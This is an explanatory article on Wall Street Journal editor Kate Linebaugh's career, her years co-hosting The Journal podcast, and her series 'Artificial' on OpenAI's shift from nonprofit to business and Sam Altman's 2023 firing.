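# Kate Linebaugh: Wall Street Journal editor and former co-host of The Journal podcast

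## Who is Kate Linebaugh, and what has she done at the Wall Street Journal?

Kate Linebaugh is a business journalist who has spent most of her career at the Wall Street Journal. She reported for the paper from Hong Kong, Detroit and New York, moved into editing in 2013, and co-hosted The Journal, the paper's daily podcast with Spotify, from 2019 to 2025. In March 2025 the paper's editor in chief, Emma Tucker, named her corporate editor, in charge of coverage of manufacturers, retailers and their employees. Readers interested in AI are most likely to know her from "Artificial: The OpenAI Story", a four-part series about the company behind ChatGPT, which she hosted in the podcast's feed in December 2023 and January 2024. Before the series, she had covered banks, cars and General Electric rather than a technology beat.

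Most of the public record of Linebaugh's newspaper career consists of staff memos. When the paper promotes an editor, a superior writes a note to the newsroom, and Chris Roush often reprints it on Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism. The memos are good evidence of her titles and duties, but they are written to congratulate her, so their praise is weak evidence of the quality of her work.

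### Indonesia, Afghanistan and Hong Kong

Linebaugh wanted to work abroad before she wanted to be a journalist. *How the WSJ podcast takes deep reporting to new audiences* (Roush, 2021) excerpts an interview from a Wall Street Journal newsletter in which she traced her interest in Indonesia to a book she got at 14. She has a history degree from the University of Michigan, but she says working and studying in Indonesia led her to choose journalism. Her first job was at an English-language paper in Jakarta.

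In 1997 Linebaugh joined Dow Jones Newswires, the real-time news service run by the Journal's publisher, as the Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia. The rupiah lost most of its value, and President Suharto resigned in May 1998 after three decades in power. In August 1999 East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, voted for independence. Linebaugh spent three years reporting on these events, according to a memo on Talking Biz News by Andrew Dowell, who later promoted her when he was chief of the Journal's corporate bureau.

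She next worked for Bloomberg, the rival financial news agency, in Hong Kong and Afghanistan. Dowell's memo places her time in Afghanistan in her Bloomberg years, before she joined the Journal. Cascade PBS's speaker biography, *Kate Linebaugh*, mentions "post-9/11 Afghanistan" in the same sentence as stories she covered for the Journal, so a reader could assume she was there for the paper. The memo is more specific, and nothing in the biography contradicts it.

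She started at the paper in its Hong Kong office, probably in 2004, as the regional reporter on investment banking and deals. Dowell gave that year, as did a memo by the paper's US editor, Glenn Hall, reprinted in *WSJ appoints new editors for U.S. news team* (Roush, 2016), and Adweek's notice of the same appointment. Another memo, posted in March 2018 in *Linebaugh named deputy U.S. coverage chief at WSJ* (Roush, 2018), credits her with 13 years at the paper, which implies 2005. The difference is probably due to rounding, since someone who joined in mid-2004 would have completed 13 years by then but not 14. The 2018 memo also lists the Asian tsunami of December 26, 2004, among her stories, which favors the earlier year. The tsunami killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and Linebaugh, a deals reporter, may have worked on the story because she speaks Indonesian.

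### Detroit, Toyota and General Electric

In 2007 she returned to the University of Michigan on a Knight-Wallace fellowship, which gives working journalists an academic year of study. When it ended in 2008, she moved to the paper's Detroit bureau as the American car industry was falling into crisis. According to Hall's memo, she covered the auto bailout, in which the US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler. Both companies went through bankruptcy in 2009.

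Toyota then recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports that some had accelerated unintentionally. The company blamed sticking pedals and floor mats that could trap the accelerator. US investigators also looked for an electronic fault but did not find one. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the defects. Linebaugh had left the Detroit bureau by then, but nearly every later summary of her career mentions the recall.

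In 2011 she moved to New York and joined the corporate bureau to cover General Electric. GE was then a conglomerate that made jet engines, power turbines and medical scanners and also ran one of the country's largest lending businesses.

Her editors gave the most detail about a series she wrote in those years on American companies' offshore cash. At the time, a company generally owed US tax on its foreign subsidiaries' profits only when it brought the money home. Many companies therefore left the profits where they were and told investors they held large sums overseas. According to Hall's summary, Linebaugh reported that much of this cash was actually in the United States.

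This was possible, despite sounding like a contradiction, because "overseas" described the money's legal owner and not necessarily its location. A subsidiary registered abroad could keep its dollars in an American bank or buy US government bonds with them without triggering the tax, but its parent company could not pay those dollars out to shareholders. The finding was evidence against the common view in the tax debate of those years that American money was stranded in foreign countries. (In December 2017, Congress changed the rules by taxing the accumulated profits whether or not they were brought home.) Dowell, writing closer to the time, credited her with uncovering "strange behaviors" by companies with their overseas cash. It is the clearest example in the memos of her work as a reporter, because the others mostly give her subject rather than what she found.

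### Editing posts before and after the podcast

Dowell made Linebaugh deputy chief of the corporate bureau in 2013. The bureau's reporters each followed a company or an industry, and together they covered consumer products, retail, telecom, industrial companies and corporate governance. Dowell said the deputy's job was to "help shepherd stories and lead reporters". In practice, an editor in that position discusses ideas with reporters and decides how much time each story deserves. She asks for another source, reworks the draft, and argues for the story with the editors who decide where it runs. Articles carry the reporter's name but usually not the editor's, so Linebaugh's contribution to the paper from 2013 on is hard to trace article by article.

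Her next two posts were outside business news. In January 2017 she took over East Coast news for the paper's US desk. The paper had just closed Greater New York, its local section, and Hall was reassigning its reporters. Linebaugh's team gained those covering New Jersey, Connecticut and Long Island, while Neal Templin got a team of eight in New York City.

Emily Nelson, the US coverage chief, wrote that Linebaugh's arrival on the desk had "ushered in 12 months of hurricanes, shootings and protests". On March 5, 2018, Nelson made her deputy US news coverage chief and singled out her running of the coverage from Parkland, Florida, where a former student had killed 17 people at a high school less than three weeks before. The deputy coverage chief works one level above a bureau, at the level where editors decide which reporters to send to a big story, who stays on the phones, and which articles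 the paper will write. This was Linebaugh's last newspaper post before she left for the podcast in 2019.

The job she came back to in 2025 did not exist when she left. In November 2024 Tucker put business, finance and economics under a single head, Marie Beaudette, arguing that readers do not see the three as separate subjects, as Roush reported in *WSJ taps Beaudette to oversee business, finance and economy* (2024). CNN (2025), which later hired Beaudette, put the combined staff at nearly 200 reporters and editors. Two months after that appointment, Tucker divided them into seven teams, in a memo that Roush (2025) reprinted in *WSJ newsroom restructures, cuts bureau chiefs*. One of the seven, Corporate, which did not yet have a leader, combined manufacturing, autos, aviation, retail, food and agriculture with the consumer coverage from Life & Work. Life & Work, previously its own coverage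 area, became a bureau for careers and management, travel and leisure, and wellness. The paper also cut some of its bureau chiefs.

Tucker gave Linebaugh the job on March 19, 2025. *WSJ taps new editors for business, finance and economics coverage* (Roush, 2025) carried the announcement the same day. In it, Tucker described Linebaugh's area as companies that "manufacture and sell things", large industries, small businesses and their workers. She would oversee the aviation, autos, food and manufacturing teams in Chicago and Detroit, the retail team, the corporate reporters in New York, and the Life & Work bureau under its new chief, Vanessa Fuhrmans. Linebaugh was one of nine editors who reported to Beaudette. Much of the coverage was familiar to her because she had covered cars from Detroit and, as deputy bureau chief, had helped run the retail and industrial coverage.

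### Departures, layoffs and her present role

The newsroom around her changed within seven months, beginning with Beaudette's departure for CNN. Roush reported the move in August 2025 in *WSJ's Beaudette leaving for CNN* (2025), and CNN confirmed it in September.

On October 15, Tucker reorganized health, science and education coverage and cut staff. TheWrap's *Wall Street Journal Lays Off a Dozen Reporters, Editors* reported that around a dozen people lost their jobs, including the department's chief, Stefanie Ilgenfritz, who had been at the paper for more than 35 years. Linebaugh's group took on more coverage. Tucker turned health, which had become a separate coverage area during the Covid-19 pandemic, into a bureau under Corporate, responsible for insurers, drug companies and the business of health. In the memo, reprinted in *WSJ restructures health, science and education, makes layoffs*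 (Roush, 2025), Tucker also merged the personal-health coverage that Linebaugh's team already had into the new bureau and said the paper would look for a bureau chief.

The group also lost people. The same day, the paper laid off Jennifer Maloney, its retail editor and deputy corporate bureau chief (Roush, 2025, *Retail editor Maloney among the WSJ cuts*). Maloney held the title that Linebaugh had taken in 2013 and had been a regular contributor to The Journal. The paper also laid off Colin Barr, who worked elsewhere in the business section (Roush, 2025, *Editor Barr among the WSJ layoffs*). Tucker had named Barr breaking-news editor for business, finance and economics in the same memo that appointed Linebaugh. It is not public whether Linebaugh had a say in any of these decisions.

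In November, Tucker gave Beaudette's post to Dan Colarusso, then senior vice president of business news at CNBC, starting December 15. *WSJ names three to news executive leadership* (Roush, 2025) reprinted the memo announcing the appointment. Under the reporting lines Tucker had set in March, this made Colarusso Linebaugh's new superior.

Linebaugh probably still ran the Corporate group in late 2026, but the evidence is indirect. The October 2025 memo is the latest known announcement to name her as its head. In July 2026 the paper was still adding reporters to the pharmaceutical beat, which Tucker had placed under her, and hired Lizzy Lawrence from the health news site STAT. *WSJ hires Lawrence to cover the pharma beat* (Roush, 2026) reports the hire but does not name the beat's editor.

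Her desk's coverage of AI and jobs is harder still to document. Tucker's January 2025 plan spread the subject across several teams. Labor markets went to Economics, so an article on AI and the unemployment rate would belong there, and the companies that build the models went to Tech & Media. Linebaugh's group, which follows employers and includes a careers and management bureau, would cover a carmaker or retail chain that cut staff and gave AI as the reason, or advise office workers on how to respond to AI. None of the memos that set out her responsibilities mentions AI. Tucker's November memo assigned the newsroom's own use of AI to Aja Whitaker-Moore, a new deputy editor in chief. Some of the paper's articles on AI and work have probably passed through Linebaugh's group since March 2025, but no public document connects her to a particular one.

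## What is The Journal, and what was her part in it?

The Journal is a podcast that The Wall Street Journal makes with Spotify. Most episodes last about 20 minutes and cover one business story, usually through a host's interview with a reporter who worked on it. Linebaugh was one of the show's two original hosts and later also became its executive editor, directing its editorial choices.

### From a staff memo to a daily show

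The Wall Street Journal came to this kind of podcast after its main rival, The New York Times, which started The Daily in early 2017. Michael Barbaro interviewed Times reporters about their stories, and by 2019 the show had about two million listens a day. That year the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, found almost 60 daily news podcasts in five countries, most of them less than 18 months old. It sorted them by length into bulletins of up to five minutes, round-ups of up to 15, and "deep-dives" of 20 minutes or more. Newspapers often chose the deep dive because it suited their strengths in analysis and explanation. The Wall Street Journal already had short briefings and a daily news podcast, What's News, but no daily show that spent a whole episode on one subject.

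In December 2018, Anthony Galloway, the paper's global head of video, told the newsroom that it would make a daily podcast with Gimlet, a New York podcast company that public radio veterans had founded in 2014. He wrote in his memo, which Talking Biz News reprinted, that the talks had begun almost a year earlier and that several of the paper's journalists had taken part in test episodes. He planned to launch in the spring and was about to advertise for an executive producer and a "reporter/host". MediaPost's *'The Wall Street Journal' Teams With Gimlet To Produce Daily Podcast* pointed out the similarity to The Daily and noted that the Washington Post had started its own weeknight show only a week before.

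Spotify bought Gimlet before The Journal existed. It announced the deal on February 6, 2019, along with its purchase of Anchor, which made tools for recording and publishing podcasts, as Reisinger (2019) reported in *Spotify Makes Major Podcast Push With Gimlet Media and Anchor Acquisitions*. Spotify planned to spend $400 million to $500 million on podcasts that year, according to Leadership Connect. The Wall Street Journal had agreed to work with a production studio and now had a partner that also controlled a large listening app. Many publishers told the Reuters Institute they feared helping such platforms build profitable businesses on publishers' work. The newspaper did not have to give up listeners elsewhere, because The Journal was also available on Apple Podcasts and other services.

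Galloway named Linebaugh and Ryan Knutson as hosts that spring. On April 3, while the show was still in development, he announced a new version of What's News in a memo, which Roush (2019) reprinted in *WSJ has relaunched its “What’s News” podcast*. What's News would come out twice a day, in the morning from London and in the afternoon from New York, and would brief listeners on the day's developments. That left The Journal to cover a single story at greater length.

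People give different dates for the launch because it happened in stages. *Cole named executive producer of The Journal podcast* (Roush, 2019) reprints a June 7 memo in which Galloway told staff that a test version would start on Thursday, June 27, with two episodes a week, and would grow to five over the summer. The episode list for The Wall Street Journal's *The Journal* shows a trailer on June 19 and the first full episode, *Here's What Might Cause a Recession*, on Wednesday, June 26, a day earlier than planned.

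After the first episode on June 26, new episodes came out on Wednesdays and Fridays until early August, when the team added Mondays. From Tuesday, September 3, the day after Labor Day, The Wall Street Journal released an episode every weekday. The two companies formally launched the show after this summer trial, probably in September, and The Mac Observer covered the launch in *Gimlet and WSJ Launching New Podcast*.

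### How an episode works

The podcast combined the paper's reporting with Gimlet's experience in producing audio. A newspaper article can open with its main finding and then give the supporting facts in order of importance. Listeners cannot skim, so a narrative podcast usually holds back some of the answer and leads up to it through scenes and people. Kellie Riordan of ABC Audio Studios in Australia told the Reuters Institute that even news podcasts build in plot points and characters. Nazanin Rafsanjani, Gimlet's head of new show development, wanted to use these methods to make business news relatable and show people how it affected their daily lives.

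In a show of this kind, the host typically talks to the reporter for much longer than the finished episode lasts. She often asks questions whose answers she already knows, because listeners do not know them. Producers choose the best parts of the recording. The team then writes narration, which the host reads between interviews, to supply dates and background missing from the conversation. Producers may also add archive clips or sound recorded on location.

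Linebaugh's job was to interview and narrate, and she does both in the opening of a January 2024 episode, the last part of The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2024), her series on OpenAI. The episode is about the weekend in November 2023 when the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. It starts with fragments of conversation, including an unexplained question about whether someone got a sandwich. Linebaugh then asks for one word to describe the weekend, and the producers run several people's answers together. One person says "a circus", and another says the first word that came to mind is one they can't say.

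She begins the narration about a minute and a half in, after listeners have heard from people who remember the events. In a few sentences, she says that Altman's firing threw the technology world into chaos, asks why the board dismissed him and how he got his job back within days, and promises answers from the paper's reporting. She then gives the series title, her own name and the episode title before an advertisement.

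An ordinary daily episode is simpler because the team has less time to make it. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Weekend of Absolute Chaos*, which covered the same events as they happened, relied on one guest, Deepa Seetharaman, who covered OpenAI for the paper. She explained what had happened and what might come next. The episode description linked to the paper's articles and to earlier episodes.

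### Co-host and executive editor

Linebaugh had to try out for the job. In the 2021 interview that Roush excerpted, she called the process rigorous and said she had likened it to an obstacle course because it took her through every step of making an episode. The job appealed to her because it would bring the paper's reporting to new audiences. Galloway's summary of her earlier career mentions no audio work.

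Knutson had covered the wireless industry for the paper for more than four years, then spent about 15 months on the business side of its parent company, Dow Jones, managing partnerships with Apple, Google and Facebook. Earlier he had worked for a public broadcaster in Oregon. Galloway wrote in the memo on Talking Biz News that Linebaugh and Knutson represented the paper and captured the tone of the show. He had originally advertised for one host.

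He gave them the title "co-hosts and news editors", so they had editorial as well as hosting duties from the start. Production was the job of a separate executive producer, at first Andrew Sussman, who had run the public radio program The World for nearly seven years. By June 7, Galloway had given the post to Jarrard Cole, a leader of the paper's video team, who took charge less than three weeks before the first episode.

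By June 2021, Linebaugh was co-host and executive editor. *Brewer named executive editor of “The Journal” podcast* (Roush, 2025) describes the executive editor as overseeing the editorial direction of the daily show and its limited series, which each tell one story over a fixed number of episodes. The article covers the August 2025 appointment of Katherine Brewer, apparently Linebaugh's successor, five months after The Wall Street Journal announced Linebaugh's move to the corporate desk.

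If the job had the same scope in Linebaugh's time, she would have helped decide which stories the show covered and how to tell them, including in many episodes she didn't host.

Jessica Mendoza began hosting *The Journal* in 2023. She had worked at NPR and the Christian Science Monitor, and before that as a radio host and television sports reporter in the Philippines. On her website, she calls herself an audio reporter and "sometimes host" of the show. For a time, the paper billed the podcast as hosted by Linebaugh and Knutson "with Jessica Mendoza". By 2026, its listing named Knutson and Mendoza as the two hosts.

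### Other series, awards and audience

Linebaugh is known to have hosted one limited series, Artificial. The show also runs recurring series, which return to a subject as events develop, with no planned end. One of these, "Trump 2.0", features the paper's political correspondent Molly Ball and follows Donald Trump's second term. That term began in January 2025, two months before the paper announced Linebaugh's new post, so she could have worked only on the series' early coverage.

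The podcast has won a Polk award, an Overseas Press Club award, an Online Journalism award, a New York Press Club award and one from SABEW, a society of business journalists, according to Roush's notice of Brewer's appointment. It was also a finalist for a duPont-Columbia award. Roush credits these honors to the podcast as a whole, without naming episodes or people, so they are not evidence that Linebaugh won any of them herself or that judges honored Artificial.

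Reliable audience figures are scarce. In October 2023, two months before Artificial began, downloads of The Journal were up 20% over the past year, according to Scire (2023), in *The Wall Street Journal debuts a new podcast with investing news*. Downloads of all the paper's podcasts, including The Journal, were up 14%, so the others as a group must have grown by less than that. These growth rates don't measure how large The Journal's audience was or how it compared with that of The Daily.

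### The daily episodes on OpenAI

The show covered OpenAI several times before it gave the company a series. *The Company Behind ChatGPT* introduced the business, and *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* looked at the people whose work helped make the chatbot's answers acceptable. In the fall of 2023, after both episodes had come out, the show's feed carried The Wall Street Journal's *A Conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Mira Murati*. Joanna Stern, the paper's personal technology columnist, asked Altman and Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about lost jobs, the data behind their models and how human a chatbot should seem.

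*OpenAI's Weekend of Absolute Chaos* followed in November, after the board fired Altman. The first part of The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* came out a few weeks later, and its description recommended three of these earlier episodes as further listening.

OpenAI remained a regular subject. On October 1, 2024, Seetharaman returned in The Wall Street Journal's *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart* (2024) to discuss the company's decision to become a for-profit corporation. Murati had announced her departure the week before. In 2026, the show covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, with Angel Au-Yeung, who had followed it from the courthouse for The Wall Street Journal.

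Mendoza hosted the trial episode, which came out after Linebaugh had left the show, and Stern interviewed Altman and Murati. It is less clear who hosted the other four. The descriptions of the two episodes with Seetharaman list her as the reporter but don't name a host. Linebaugh was a regular host throughout 2023 and 2024 and may have hosted some of the four. She probably had editorial responsibility for them if she was still executive editor, but Artificial is the only OpenAI coverage on the podcast that she is known to have hosted.

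## How does Artificial tell OpenAI's change from nonprofit to big business?

In Artificial, Linebaugh attributes OpenAI's change mostly to the price of computing. OpenAI's researchers found that larger language models worked better, but donors could not pay for them, so the company's leaders took investors' money on terms that clashed with what the founders had promised in 2015. The first three episodes follow the company from its founding to ChatGPT, and the fourth turns to Altman's firing.

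### Making the series

Linebaugh's team had started work before the firing. In episode 2 she says they interviewed Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early OpenAI donor, in September 2023. The trailer came out on November 29, eight days after OpenAI announced Altman's return. Episode 1 followed on December 3, episode 2 on December 10 and, after a holiday break, episode 3 on January 7, 2024. All three came out on Sundays, so they didn't replace the weekday show.

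Laura Morris produced episode 2, and The Wall Street Journal's credits list her as one of two producers of the last episode. Maria Byrne edited the series. The paper's technology reporters supplied much of the material and appear as guests. Deepa Seetharaman is in episodes 2 and 4, and Keach Hagey and Berber Jin join her in episode 4. Altman declined to comment for episode 2, so listeners hear him only in other people's recordings, including a 2018 podcast.

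### The dinner and the founding ideals

Episode 1, "The Dream", covers a 2015 dinner about AI and the ideals behind OpenAI's founding later that year. The producers state their argument in advance in *Introducing*, The Wall Street Journal's short description of the series, where they write that to reach the top of the field, OpenAI's leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals". They also define AGI there as an AI that could do most jobs better than a human. In episode 2, Linebaugh defines it more loosely as a machine at least as smart as a human. The producers' definition makes it easier to see why investors might be interested.

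She goes over OpenAI's ideals again in episode 2. Its leaders had promised to share their research, build AGI safely, and work for the good of the world instead of for shareholders. The founders wrote that they wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Altman has since questioned how people tell this story. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in March 2025, Ben Thompson asked him about the famous dinner with Elon Musk at the Rosewood hotel. Altman agreed that the dinner was meant for talking about AI, but said it "gets mythologized forever" although there were many dinners that year, several of them with Musk. His correction is small, but starting the story with a single evening makes the founding look more decisive than he remembers. By his account, OpenAI began as one of six research projects at Y Combinator, the startup incubator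 he then ran, and he got drawn in gradually.

He told Stratechery that the founders chose a nonprofit because they expected to run a research lab and publish papers. They had no product in mind and did not yet realize how expensive the computers would become. He said he would have set it up differently if he had known then what he knows now.

If that is right, the founders gave up less than the producers suggest, because they had never weighed their ideals against the cost. But Altman had reasons to play down the original promise in March 2025, when Musk was suing OpenAI over it and the company was trying to change its legal form. The founders' statements from 2015 are better evidence of what they promised, though Altman's account of what they failed to foresee is believable.

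### From Amazon reviews to GPT-3

Episode 2, "Selling Out", is the best example of how the team builds an episode. It starts with a person, moves to a technical idea and ends in a fight over money.

Melanie Subbiah is a 28-year-old AI researcher who preferred reading and writing to computers as a child. For her college thesis in 2016, she trained a language model on about 100,000 five-sentence stories. She gave the model a first line, and it wrote the rest. Its characters often got nervous and went to buy a car. Linebaugh asks where the model learned that, and Subbiah doesn't know. Subbiah reads a few of the stories aloud and admits that they were the good ones.

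Linebaugh then turns to Alec Radford, an early OpenAI employee who trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews in 2017. She says it worked by guessing the next word. Such a model starts with random guesses. The computer gives it part of a real review, compares its guess with the actual text, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. After many millions of rounds, the guesses are good. To write a new review, the model repeatedly makes a guess and adds it to the text.

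Radford's model had unexpectedly also learned to tell praise from complaint, although nobody had labeled the reviews. Tracking a customer's mood helps the model guess what comes next, because what a customer writes after "I took it out of the box and" depends on whether they are pleased. An AI voice reads a positive sample about a hammock that "holds its shape" and a negative one about a gizmo that was a waste of money.

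Linebaugh simplifies two things here. Radford's model predicted the next character, while the later GPT models work with words and pieces of words. His team also got happy or angry reviews by setting the value of a single unit inside the model that tracked the reviewer's mood, not by asking for them as a ChatGPT user would. Her explanation still holds with both corrections, and the second makes the discovery more striking than it sounds in the episode.

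OpenAI's researchers wanted to know what a bigger model would learn. They used the transformer, a Google design that processes text more efficiently, and trained a new model on 7,000 self-published novels. It could pick the right ending for a short story and answer some reading questions meant for middle schoolers. In 2019, they trained GPT-2 on text from 45 million web links, and it could write a plausible news report about North Korea. Subbiah, by then at another technology company, thought GPT-2 was far better than anything she had seen. Ben Mann, another researcher, decided that the technology would change the world. Both joined OpenAI and worked on GPT-3.

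Linebaugh doesn't mention that OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Altman told Stratechery that the model was probably safe but that some colleagues were very concerned, and that he regrets some of the language they used. The omission matters for her argument because OpenAI gave up some openness over safety concerns months before the Microsoft deal, so money can't explain every broken promise.

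GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2. Its training text included books, English Wikipedia and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Training took months, and Mann compares starting it to launching a rocket, because every part had to work together the first time. The finished model was slow, but it could write simple software, poetry and a decent recipe for breakfast burritos. The producers help listeners measure the progress by bringing back Subbiah, who had gone from the nervous car buyers to GPT-3 in about four years.

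She also helped test GPT-3 for faults. Her team checked whether it tended to use "he" or "she" for people in particular professions, and reported in their paper that it was biased. An academic outside the company asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into a mosque, and it produced a joke about terrorists. When he changed the prompt to two Christians and a church, it described a cheerful Sunday morning. GPT-3 can give a different answer each time, so one pair of stories doesn't show how common the problem was. The comparison still explains the test well to listeners, because he changed the religion and kept the scene the same. Linebaugh blames the training data, most of which came from the internet.

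### The for-profit arm and the Microsoft deal

Musk stopped giving money when he left OpenAI in 2018, and Altman had to replace it. He called Hoffman, who had already pledged $10 million and now offered about $50 million more. Hoffman also joined the nonprofit board. He remembers Altman asking him in front of the whole staff what he would do if Altman neglected safety. Hoffman eventually answered that he would fire him, and Altman was delighted. Hoffman told this story two months before the board did fire Altman, and listeners heard it three weeks afterward. (He had left the board by then.)

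OpenAI needed billions of dollars, which Seetharaman says donors were unlikely to give. Altman considered government funding and a new cryptocurrency. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm, and the directors' duty was to the mission of building safe AGI for everyone. Altman said in a podcast that OpenAI needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

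Linebaugh doesn't say how much was "too much". OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was generous, but leaving it out makes the arrangement sound more like an ordinary company with an unusual board than it was.

The Microsoft deal began in the summer of 2018, when Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in a stairwell at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and pitched OpenAI to him. Talks picked up that winter. Mann helped prepare demonstrations of coding, creative writing, translation and math, though the math didn't work very well yet. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in exchange for the sole right to license OpenAI's technology for future products. The deal also gave OpenAI the computing power it needed.

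Some employees feared that Microsoft would sell products based on the technology before anyone had tested them enough. Mann says the deal felt "kind of scary" because a large company's incentives differ from a small one's. Around the end of 2020, 11 employees left, including senior researchers, and some of them founded Anthropic. Mann was one of the founders, but Linebaugh doesn't tell listeners this until near the end of the episode, after they have heard his worries. He saw these events firsthand, but he is also describing a competitor.

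She presents the departures as a result of the deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best known of those who left, denied in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had left over Microsoft or because they opposed selling products. He said they cared about how OpenAI went about selling them and whether they could trust its leaders. Each account may be true of some of the 11 employees who left.

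The order of the episode also hides the Microsoft deal's role in making GPT-3 possible. Linebaugh covers GPT-3 first, in the half of the episode where it impresses everyone, and then says that, while the team dealt with its faults, OpenAI had to work out how to pay for everything. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, ten months after the deal, which had frightened some of the staff, and trained it on computers that Microsoft provided. Her argument about cost would have been stronger in chronological order.

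In a reply that Linebaugh reads out, OpenAI said its mission and guiding principles had not changed. The claim about the mission is defensible, because a company can pursue safe AGI for everyone under many legal forms. It is much harder to accept that the principles stayed the same, since the founders had wanted to be free of any need to make money for investors, and from 2019 OpenAI had investors who expected a return. Altman was more careful with Stratechery, saying that the mission had stayed the same while OpenAI's structure and plans had been "some good and some bad".

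### ChatGPT and its critics

Episode 3 covers ChatGPT, which turned this arrangement into a large business. According to The Wall Street Journal's summary, OpenAI launched it with low expectations, saw it become one of the fastest-growing consumer apps in history, and moved quickly to make money from it while critics pointed out serious problems.

Other accounts also describe low expectations. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted an article from The Atlantic about a betting pool at OpenAI on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the company's president said ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Altman said in the Stratechery interview that his staff had been spoiled. They had finished training GPT-4 that August, and the older GPT-3.5 no longer impressed them. He pushed to release the chatbot with GPT-3.5 anyway, partly because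 he thought introducing a chat window and GPT-4 together would be too much of a shock.

The people who objected in 2019 had worried that Microsoft would rush out a product. Three years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT itself, and according to the passage Willison quoted, many employees who weren't directly involved didn't notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. That doesn't mean nobody tested it.

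For further reading, the producers recommended a Wall Street Journal article about the outcry over AI companies' use of internet content. Every model in episode 2 learned from other people's writing, but the episode uses the vampire novels for comedy, and nobody asks whether the novelists agreed. On December 27, 2023, 11 days before episode 3 came out, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, also had a stake in how AI companies used its content, and it licensed its articles to OpenAI in May 2024.

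### The restructuring and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has since replaced the structure that Linebaugh describes. In 2024, it decided to become a for-profit corporation and planned to end the nonprofit's control. The Wall Street Journal said Seetharaman's episode on the news was about a "permanent change to OpenAI's ethos" and sent listeners back to Artificial. In May 2025, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

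OpenAI completed a different version of the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the corporation's board and took about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Investors now hold ordinary stock, and their returns are no longer capped.

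This mostly supports the producers' argument, since OpenAI had given up the one fixed limit on what investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control, which the producers might not have predicted in 2023, but it took pressure from two state governments. It is unclear how much power that control gives the nonprofit in practice. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes OpenAI as "technically" under a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the board had full legal power to fire Altman but still had to take him back.

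By June 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It had beaten Musk in court the month before. O'Brien reports that the judge dismissed the case because the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether the founders had broken their promise.

Altman then put off the listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him in September saying that OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on working with governments, a reason the founders would have liked. Investors were also becoming harder to persuade. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covered a new round in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation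 of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to no more than $20 billion after interest was weaker than it expected. The delay is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI can still put safety ahead of money, since it may not have given up much by waiting.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its founders had worked at OpenAI and seen its bargain firsthand. They set up a public benefit corporation from the start, then took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. On June 1, 2026, a week before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it was preparing its own listing. The two companies had different leaders and legal forms but ended up seeking the same kind of money, as one would expect if Linebaugh is right about the cost of computing.

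## How does the series explain Sam Altman's firing, and what does it say about AI risk?

In the last episode of Artificial, Linebaugh explains Altman's firing as a loss of trust. Four of OpenAI's six directors had come to believe that he misled people, including them, and on November 17, 2023, they removed him without giving examples. Most of what the people involved have said since then supports her explanation. They have also said that some of the directors' complaints about his honesty concerned safety, which Linebaugh leaves out.

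### The case against Altman

Wall Street Journal reporters spoke to dozens of people for the story, including current and former OpenAI employees, investors and friends of Altman. Seetharaman tells Linebaugh that the directors' doubts built up like paper cuts, none of them fatal.

One of the disputes was over an academic paper co-written by Helen Toner, an independent director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The paper criticized the way OpenAI released ChatGPT and praised Anthropic. Altman told her it was inappropriate for a director to publish this. (She later told the board she wished she had phrased things better.) He then spoke to the other directors one at a time to try to get her removed, and gave the false impression that one of the independent directors was on his side. The directors found this out when they compared what he had told them.

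Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, had a different grievance. Altman had told him that he would set the company's research direction, then gave another researcher a role that seemed to carry the same responsibility. Sutskever brought the board a list of about 20 incidents in which, he said, Altman had misled executives. He and the three independent directors discussed it privately for weeks. Meanwhile, a group of senior executives came to the board with their own list and said Altman was pitting people against each other. As Seetharaman understands it, Sutskever then told the directors Altman should go.

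These disputes mattered so much partly because the board was small. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI (Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman), so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, his opponents would have had only three votes.

Linebaugh also looks at Altman's earlier jobs. Employees at his first startup, Loopt, twice urged its board to fire him, and some partners at Y Combinator thought he was often absent and promoted himself ahead of the organization. Altman has said he doesn't recall any complaints at Loopt beyond the annual review of the chief executive. Similar complaints from different people at three companies are more convincing than complaints from only one company. But reporters who look for old grievances right after a famous firing will usually find some.

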